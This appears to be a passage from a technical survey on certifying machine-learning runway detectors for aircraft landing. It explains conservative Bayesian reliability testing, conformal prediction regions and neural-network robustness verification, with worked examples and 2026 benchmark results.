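One reply to the infeasibility argument is that assessors have evidence besides the test. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for using such evidence, now called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which an assessor can rarely justify. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion also depends heavily on the shape of the prior.

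Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. In their main example, the assessor states the lowest physically possible failure rate and a confidence θ that the actual rate is at most ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the lowest confidence after the test.

For a test without failures, one can work out the worst prior directly. It puts all of θ at ε, the highest rate that the assessor's statement allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the required limit b, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After T hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

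θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)).

If an assessor is 90 per cent confident before the test that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, it takes 8.3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹, compared with 3 × 10⁹ hours under the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues point out that these are different kinds of confidence. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the rate is within the limit, whereas under the rule of three, a system with a worse rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

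The saving is large, but the fleet of 100 aircraft would still need 8,300 years to complete the test. With only a million hours of testing, an assessor would have to start at 94.996 per cent confidence to reach 95 per cent. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore doesn't make testing practical for catastrophic failures, but it does for major ones, which have a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. With 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁶, the test requires only 83,000 hours, which the fleet could fly in a year.

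The prior confidence also has to come from somewhere. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest a source for conventional aircraft software. They argue that careful development gives assessors a probability P that the program contains no relevant faults at all. If a faulty program fails with probability q per flight, the probability of n flights without a failure is

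P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't shrink as the number of flights grows, so with P = 0.99, the chance of no failure is at least 99 per cent over the entire life of an aircraft type. To keep the second term high, Rushby and colleagues propose first justifying only six months of operation with a small fleet, then using that experience to justify the next six months with a larger one. They call this bootstrapping and argue that it explains how aircraft certification already works. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of avoiding failure over a limited future period.

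A runway detector with a measurable error rate is not fault-free, so the first term does not apply to it. Salako and Zhao make the same point about self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing prior confidence from simpler safety functions that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. In the landing system, such a function might reject an impossible runway shape or a sudden jump in position. The function justifies a high θ only if it catches the errors that the detector makes.

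Earlier test results may not carry over when the network or the airports change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same version of the software, so testing would have to start again after retraining unless the assessor can justify reusing earlier evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how evidence could be reused when the surroundings change. In its example, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting give 84.4 per cent confidence. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises this to 89.9 per cent, and more old scenarios add little.

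Doubts about independence can even make failure-free tests lower an assessor's confidence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that a program's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per test, and needs to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴. If the assessor thinks that test results might be positively correlated, failure-free tests at first raise confidence but eventually lower it. A program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has almost no chance of passing a million independent tests, so a long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the check on the answers misses failures. A few isolated failures can then support more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can expose errors.

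The results also depend on the exact claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for predicting that a program will handle its next m inputs correctly. This prior differs from the worst prior for claiming that the failure rate is below a limit, so an assessor can't assume that a prior that is cautious for one claim is cautious for the other.

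The remaining option is to require less reliability from the network. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. By the rule of three, showing 10⁻⁴ per approach takes 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, or 500 hours of video at one minute per approach. To reach 10⁻⁷ per approach, the pilot and the other systems would have to catch all but one in a thousand of the detector's failures. Developers would have to measure that proportion on approaches where the detector fails. Those are likely to be the approaches with glare or worn markings, where the pilot also has the most trouble seeing.

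## Prediction regions with guaranteed coverage

A held-out test gives one error rate for the whole network. Conformal prediction adds an error margin to each answer, in the form of a region that contains the true runway corners with a stated probability. It works with any trained network and needs only some labelled images not used in training and an assumption about how those images relate to each new image.

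### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For the runway detector, it has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how far an answer is from the truth, for example the largest horizontal or vertical error in any of the four corners, in pixels.
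2. Compute this score on n labelled images, the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted miss rate. Call this score q.
4. On each new image, draw a square around every predicted corner, reaching q pixels in each direction.

With n = 999 and a coverage target of 99 per cent, α is 0.01 and k is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 6 pixels, the squares on every new image are 12 pixels wide. All four true corners then lie inside their squares with probability at least 99 per cent.

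An inaccurate network gets the same guarantee, but with bigger squares. The choice of score also affects their size. A fixed margin in pixels makes little sense for a runway that is 7 pixels wide at first and 140 pixels wide later. The developer can instead divide each error by the network's estimate of its likely error, so the squares scale with the estimate. The guarantee holds even if the estimates are bad, but the squares will then be too large on some images and too small on others.

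### Proof from exchangeability

Images are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. I.i.d. images are exchangeable, and so are images drawn at random without replacement from a fixed set.

Since the network is fixed, the 999 calibration scores and the new image's unknown score are exchangeable too. If no two of these 1,000 scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is at most q exactly when it is among the 990 smallest, which has probability 990/1,000. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the general value as k/(n + 1), which is never more than 1/(n + 1) above the target. Ties can only raise the coverage.

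This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as over new images. A developer has only one calibration set, and its errors may happen to be unusually small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows how much the actual coverage varies between calibration sets if the images are i.i.d. For n = 999 and k = 990, the coverage has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 98.4 per cent. A developer who wants 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 99 per cent can use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th.

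### Very low miss rates

The position k can't exceed n, because there are only n scores. A useful region therefore requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means 99 images for a miss rate of 1 per cent and 999,999,999 for a miss rate of 10⁻⁹. With a billion images, q is the largest error among them, so a single bad label could make the squares useless.

Even then, the miss rate is 10⁻⁹ only on average over calibration sets. The developer's own set has a 37 per cent chance of giving a higher rate. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires three billion images, the same number that the rule of three gives.

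If all 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 were exchangeable and available for calibration, the lowest miss rate that could be guaranteed would be 9 × 10⁻⁶ per image. If only its 130 or so test airports are exchangeable, the developer can score each airport by its worst image, and the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is about 1 in 131, or 0.8 per cent of airports.

### Average and conditional coverage

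The coverage guarantee is an average over images, so coverage can be far below the target in rare conditions such as fog. A crew flying in fog would want conditional coverage, which means 99 per cent for this runway in this fog:

P(region contains the true corners | image = x) ≥ 1 − α for every image x.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and later Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for every possible distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result that, when inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce regions of infinite expected length at almost every input.

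The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a short proof. It takes any image x and any corner position y, however implausible, and changes the distribution slightly so that with probability ε it produces x with the label y. Under the changed distribution, y is the correct answer for x, so the method must include y in its region for x with probability at least 1 − α. But with 999 calibration images and ε equal to one in a million, there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the calibration data contain the added example. The method therefore behaves almost identically under both distributions, and must include y almost as often under the original one. Since y can be any position and ε can be as small as we like, the region must contain each position with probability at least 1 − α.

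The argument barely changes for digital images, which are not continuous, because a camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. Avoiding its conclusion requires an assumption about the distribution, for example that similar images have similar errors. Nobody has proved this for neural networks and photographs of runways.

Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, which is coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all inputs. Raising the overall coverage to 1 − αδ achieves this. For example, 99 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 1 per cent of images would require overall coverage of 99.99 per cent. They prove that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of images that have nothing in common.

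### Coverage by group

Mondrian conformal prediction achieves coverage for a limited number of groups that the developer chooses before calibration. It sorts the calibration images into these groups and computes a separate q for each. The images within a group are still exchangeable, so the same proof applies. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this method among several partial ways around the impossibility result.

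Every group needs enough calibration images of its own. Three distance bands and four kinds of weather make 12 groups, so 99 per cent coverage in each group takes at least 1,188 images in total. Splitting each group by airport, with 130 airports, raises the minimum to more than 154,000. Fog in general is a feasible group, but groups as narrow as a particular runway in a particular fog soon have too few images.

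Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested separate calibration for each weather condition on road images. They used conformal risk control, a variant that limits an average loss instead of a miss probability, and set a limit of 20 per cent on the average share of objects that the detector missed. With a single confidence threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept the share between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

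Results were much worse at night. Thresholds calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects, and separate night thresholds met the limit only with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The system also has to identify which group of conditions it is in, and Taylor and colleagues report that their camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

### The runway-detection study

Zouzou and colleagues tested split conformal prediction on runway bounding boxes. They fine-tuned two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic LARD images and used 2,886 more for validation. The test set had 2,315 real and synthetic images, and they ran the conformal experiments on 20 per cent of it, about 463 images.

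Each side of the box has its own score. The additive score is the number of pixels by which the true side lies outside the predicted one. The multiplicative score divides this by the predicted box's width or height. On average, the additive method moved the left side of YOLOv5's predicted boxes out by 11.8 pixels and the right side by 8.9. A box 20 pixels wide doubles in width, while one 400 pixels wide grows by 5 per cent. The multiplicative method widens both by the same proportion.

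The target coverage was 70 per cent, so α was 0.3. Zouzou and colleagues allowed each of the four sides a 7.5 per cent chance of a miss, a quarter of α, so by the union bound the chance of a miss on at least one side is at most 30 per cent.

They also defined conformal mAP, a stricter version of mean average precision (mAP) that requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box.

| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin per side | Stretch | Usual mAP | Conformal mAP |
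|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | – | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, additive | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 1.16 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 1.13 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, none | – | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, additive | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 1.13 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 1.11 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

Stretch is the average square root of the ratio of a box's new area to its old area, so a stretch of 1.16 means a typical box grew by about a third in area. The square root of the enlarged boxes' area averaged between 189 and 200 pixels.

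The original detectors can have a near-zero conformal mAP even if their boxes are close to the true ones. If each side of a tight box is independently as likely to fall just inside the true side as just outside it, the box contains the whole runway only once in 16 times. Zouzou and colleagues also calculated the score across a range of thresholds that require the predicted box to contain between 80 and 100 per cent of the true box. The original detectors then score 47 and 52, and the versions with enlarged boxes score about 81 or 82. Many of the original boxes therefore cut off only a small part of the true box, though that part can include a corner of the runway.

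All four versions exceeded the 70 per cent target. Zouzou and colleagues attribute this to the equal split of α among the sides, which makes the regions larger than necessary when several sides miss on the same image. Scoring each image by its worst side would avoid the split. The ranking of the four versions is uncertain, because with 463 images each coverage figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points even if the images are independent.

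The study shows that the method works on runway images, but with a coverage of 77 per cent, nearly one box in four cuts off part of the runway. A lower α would produce larger boxes, but the paper reports no results for one. The guarantee also covers only boxes that the researchers could pair with a true runway. If the detector finds no runway, there is no box to enlarge. *SCORE* (2026), which concerns flight in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, states that obstacles a sensor never perceived cannot be certified, and calls this "a property of the theorem rather than a fixable gap". This is a serious limitation for traffic detection, where the main danger is an aircraft that the network fails to detect.

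### Regions for the aircraft's position

Two later studies of runway images address the corners and the aircraft's position, but they rely on calibrated probability models rather than conformal coverage. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) trains a network to predict its own corner errors and rejects inconsistent sets of corners. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) draws 95 per cent ellipses around the corners and compares the resulting aircraft position with differential GPS.

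*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what aviation requires. A protection level is a limit that the position error exceeds with at most a stated probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. Satellite navigation already uses such limits. The calculation assumes that corner errors normally follow a bell curve. It finds the worst error in a single corner that a consistency check could miss, and adds the resulting position shift to the margin for ordinary noise.

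Four corners supply eight pixel coordinates, while position and orientation together have six unknowns. The two spare coordinates allow the check to cover one wrong corner but not two. If another instrument supplies the orientation, the method can cover two.

The bell curve allows very low error probabilities to be estimated without millions of images. An error above 5.3 standard deviations has a probability of 10⁻⁷, whereas a conformal region with that miss rate needs about ten million calibration examples. But this estimate assumes that the curve still holds for errors far larger than any in the data. If the standard deviation were five times larger on one image in a thousand, errors beyond the same limit would be about 2,900 times more frequent. The fault term is meant to cover such cases, but it depends on the probability that a corner is faulty. Bruvik and colleagues have to assume this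 probability, because no one has measured it for neural networks as engineers have for satellites.

Conformal prediction can also produce a region for position. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) use a method by Yang and Pavone to locate a spacecraft from 11 known points on its body. They draw a disc around each predicted point, with one calibrated threshold for all of them, and keep every pose that would place all the points inside their discs. If the discs contain the true points, this set contains the true pose, so it has the same coverage guarantee. The same geometry would work with four surveyed runway corners.

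### Changed conditions

Chenni and colleagues also measured the effect of calibrating on images that differ from those in operation. They calibrated on synthetic images with a target coverage of 90 per cent, then tested on photographs of a mock-up under soft light and under a harsh lamp. Sometimes no pose fits all the discs, and the empty set is a sign that something is wrong. A failure is silent when the set looks normal but excludes the true pose.

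| Calibration images | Test light | Coverage | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Soft | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Synthetic | Harsh | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Synthetic, altered to look real | Soft | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Synthetic, altered to look real | Harsh | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Coverage after ordinary synthetic calibration fell to 10.4 and 1.5 per cent, against a target of 70 per cent. For the last two rows, a second network changed the appearance of the synthetic images but not their geometry, so the labels remained correct. This restored the coverage, but the typical disc radius in the example images grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The second network also learned from unlabelled photographs taken in the test conditions, which a developer may not have in advance.

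A runway detector faces the same problem if its developer calibrates it on LARD's rendered images and then flies it with a real camera. Coverage is still at least 1 − α − d, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of scores in calibration and in operation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of scores. In the harsh light, d must have been at least 0.24. Measuring d requires labelled images from operation, and a developer with enough of those could recalibrate instead.

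### Video

Successive video frames are not exchangeable either, even if conditions stay the same. The runway grows steadily in the image during an approach, so the order of the frames is obvious. Errors also persist from frame to frame, so coverage of 99 per cent over all frames could mean that the region misses the runway throughout one approach in a hundred.

The developer can restore exchangeability by treating each approach as one example and scoring it by its worst frame. With 99 exchangeable approaches, the largest score gives a margin that covers the runway in every frame of a new approach with probability 99 per cent. The margin will be wide. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ per approach in this way would require ten million approaches.

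### Weighted and online methods

If the mix of conditions changes in a known way, the developer can weight the calibration scores. Suppose fog makes up 2 per cent of calibration images but 10 per cent of those in operation. Each fog image then gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.92, and q becomes a weighted quantile. This restores the average guarantee if the weights are right and the distribution of images within each group is unchanged. Weighting can't help with conditions missing from the calibration set.

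*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) weights the calibration examples using weights that the developer fixes in advance, for example higher ones for recent data. The guaranteed coverage is 1 − α minus a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the data's distribution would change if the new example swapped places with one of the calibration examples. Taylor and colleagues note that this penalty is unknown in practice, so the developer has to choose the weights by judgement.

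Online conformal prediction drops the assumption about the distribution and adjusts the margin q after each frame, increasing it by η(1 − α) if the region missed and decreasing it by ηα if it didn't, where η is a step size. If errors always lie between 0 and B pixels, q can't drift far outside that range, because a negative margin always misses and a margin above B never does. Summing the updates shows that after T frames the observed miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). With B = 20 and η = 1, the difference is at most 2.6 percentage points over the 820 frames of one approach and 0.03 percentage points over 100 approaches.

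This guarantee holds for any sequence of images, even one chosen by an adversary, but only as a long-run average. With α = 0.01, the method could miss on eight consecutive frames just before landing and still meet its target for the approach. The method also needs the true corner positions after every frame. A test aircraft can get them from differential GPS, but an aircraft with such an accurate position source would have little need for the camera.

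## Robustness certificates for small image changes

A robustness certificate proves that no change from a stated set can alter a network's output for a particular image beyond a stated limit. Engineers want such proofs because changes too faint for a person to notice can make an ordinary network give a completely different answer. Each certificate applies to one image, whereas conformal coverage is an average over the images that might come next.

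### Perturbation sets and properties

The perturbation set contains every altered image that the proof has to cover. The usual choice lets each colour value in an image x change by at most ε:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball. On a scale from 0 to 1 with 256 brightness levels, ε = 2/255 lets each value change by up to two levels, independently of the others. The other common choice is the ℓ2 ball, which limits the length of the change, √((x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + …), to a radius r. It allows a large change in a few pixels or a tiny one in all of them.

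The proof also needs a property that must hold for every image in the set. For a classifier, the property is usually that the highest-scoring class stays the same. For the runway network, it could be that no predicted corner moves by more than three pixels or, if the true corner positions are labeled, that every predicted corner stays within five pixels of its true position.

Testing can't establish either property. With ε = 2/255, a 512 by 512 pixel colour image has up to 5^786,432 altered versions. An attack program can search for a harmful one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

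### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range, and calculates the ranges in each layer from those in the layer before. A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how it works. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness changes of two pixels, each between −1 and 1 grey level, and let y be the resulting shift of a runway corner, in pixels:

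z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

With no change in brightness, y is 0. Suppose an engineer has to prove that the corner never moves by more than 2.5 pixels.

1. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 4.

This bound is too loose to prove the property, although the property is true. The first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection, and the resulting slack tends to grow from layer to layer in a deep network.

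### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. If a ReLU's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, its output never rises above the line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

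y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The terms in x₂ cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and some verifiers tune these slopes by gradient ascent.

A bound of 3 is still not good enough. Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem at the point where a ReLU bends:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
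- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs z₁, and the relaxation gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This case needs another split.
  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The corner therefore moves by at most 2 pixels, which proves the property. All three methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false property if the computer does the arithmetic exactly. Only branch and bound is also complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. This can take very long, because 50 neurons that might each be on or off allow up to about 10¹⁵ cases.

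### NP-hardness

A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a complete verifier for ReLU networks and proved that the verification problem is NP-hard. One can show this hardness by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The goal of the puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

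Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the sum of their outputs is zero exactly when the puzzle is solved. The inputs could also take values like ½, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero between 0 and 1 only at the two ends. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes both the clause sum and the sum of these differences zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and so every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

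This describes the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that uses 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

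### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition that produced the ACAS Xu results. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before, with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

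| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
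| VGGNet-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the network of 138 million weights, partly because some of its instances change only a single pixel, but failed on more than a third of the instances for the tiny transformers. The solve rates also don't measure the share of images on which a network is robust. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had left out images that a simple relaxation could already certify.

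Two researchers created the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances without an incorrect answer. Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One verifier reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other managed more than 123. Nobody can tell from the results whether those proofs are right, because the benchmark mostly excludes images with known counterexamples. An aircraft maker would therefore want proofs that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

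The time limit for each CIFAR-100 image was 100 seconds. With that limit, checking the 820 images of one landing approach would take up to 23 hours, and a CIFAR-100 image is only 32 pixels wide. In the extended track, one benchmark from the aerospace company Collins has 1.2 million input values, about the size of a real camera image. Several verifiers found counterexamples for all six of its instances, but finding a counterexample is often much easier than proving that none exists.

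### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier f on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This procedure defines a new classifier g, and the certificate applies to g, not to f. The method works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyse the network's arithmetic.

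Let p be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and suppose p is more than one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that g then gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t.

To see why, suppose the image moves by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The winning answer loses the most votes if a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement, separates it from the other answers. Because the answer has probability p, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After the move, the probability of the answer is still at least

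Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

a bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives in an equivalent form. It stays above one half, and the answer keeps its majority, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. This limits the combined change across all pixels, whose values range from 0 to 1. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If they all change by the same amount c, the change has length c√786,432, or about 887c. A uniform brightness change of 0.58/887 = 0.00065, about one sixth of a grey level, therefore reaches the limit.

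An ordinary camera can't record such a small change. Covering a change of one full grey level across the whole image would take a radius of 3.5, and with p = 0.99 the noise would need a standard deviation of 381 grey levels on a scale that has only 256. A radius of 0.58 does allow a single colour value to change by 148 levels, so the certificate is more useful against a faulty pixel than against a thin cloud passing in front of the sun.

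The developer can't calculate p exactly and must estimate it from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is 0.80. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 0.95.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, note that certification typically takes tens of thousands of runs per image. For an aircraft processing ten images a second, 10,000 runs per image would mean 100,000 runs a second on board. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a direct calculation. It cut the computation for each certificate by nearly a factor of ten on standard benchmarks and ran up to 494 times faster on small computers. They also note that smoothing often needs a network trained on noisy images, which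 can lower its accuracy on clean ones.

### Certified training and its cost

Unlike ordinary training, certified training keeps a verifier's bounds tight by including them in the loss. At each step, the developer propagates intervals through the network and penalises it if the worst outputs those intervals allow would be wrong. Pure interval training restricts the network severely, so the leading methods combine this penalty with the loss on images that an attack program has altered.

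Another approach limits the network's sensitivity through its design. A network is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every image x and every change δ. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, and a designer can build every layer with a constant of 1. If a two-class network outputs a score f(x) whose sign determines the class, no change shorter than |f(x)|/L can flip the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, emphasise that such a certificate costs only one run of the network.

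The table lists leading results from 2026 for methods that give certificates without sampling. The ℓ∞ rows come from Ladner and colleagues, and the ℓ2 rows come from the Lipschitz networks in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's prediction is correct and provably stays the same throughout the perturbation set.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
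|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, the Lipschitz networks are much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. They have two billion weights, but the better one classifies only 57.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly, while the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained averaged 75.9 per cent. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, even the ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a uniform brightness change of only two thirds of a grey level.

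Results on CIFAR-10 are better, partly because Hu and colleagues trained the network in the table on additional images from a generative model. A smaller version trained without those images had an accuracy of 85.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 73.2 per cent at the smallest radius.

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose a distant runway is 16 grey levels brighter than grass, and ε is 8 levels. Darkening the runway by 8 levels gives the same picture as brightening a patch of plain grass by 8. No classifier can label every picture in both images' perturbation sets correctly, because the two sets share a picture. Distant runways, which have little contrast and cover few pixels, are the most likely to cause this conflict.

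Limited verification time can also lower certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A wider network for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 60.3 per cent at ε = 2/255, below the 66.0 per cent in the table. But 14.3 per cent of its images were still undecided, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

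### What a certificate covers

A stability certificate does not show that a detector's predictions are accurate. The detector with a silent last layer passes every stability test at any ε because it predicts the same four corners for every image. A verifier could also certify the wrong corners from a detector that marks the start of the pavement instead of the landing threshold.

Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it requires labels, which test images have and images captured in flight do not. A Lipschitz network can compute a radius for each new image. The radius measures how far the image would have to change before the answer could change, but it can't be used to tell whether the answer is right.

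A proof for one video frame doesn't cover the frames next to it. If an aircraft approaches the runway at 70 metres per second and its camera takes ten images a second, it is 7 metres closer in each new frame. When the edge of a white marking moves into the next pixel, that pixel can change by a hundred grey levels, far more than the two that ε = 2/255 allows. A proof that covers camera movement needs a separate perturbation set for that movement.

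A developer needs statistics to say anything about unseen images. The developer can treat "correct and certified" as a pass-or-fail result for each test image and apply Hoeffding's inequality, as in any held-out test. For the CIFAR-10 network with 66.0 per cent certified accuracy on 10,000 test images, certified accuracy on new images is at least 64.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound again requires i.i.d. images.

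### Certificates for object detectors

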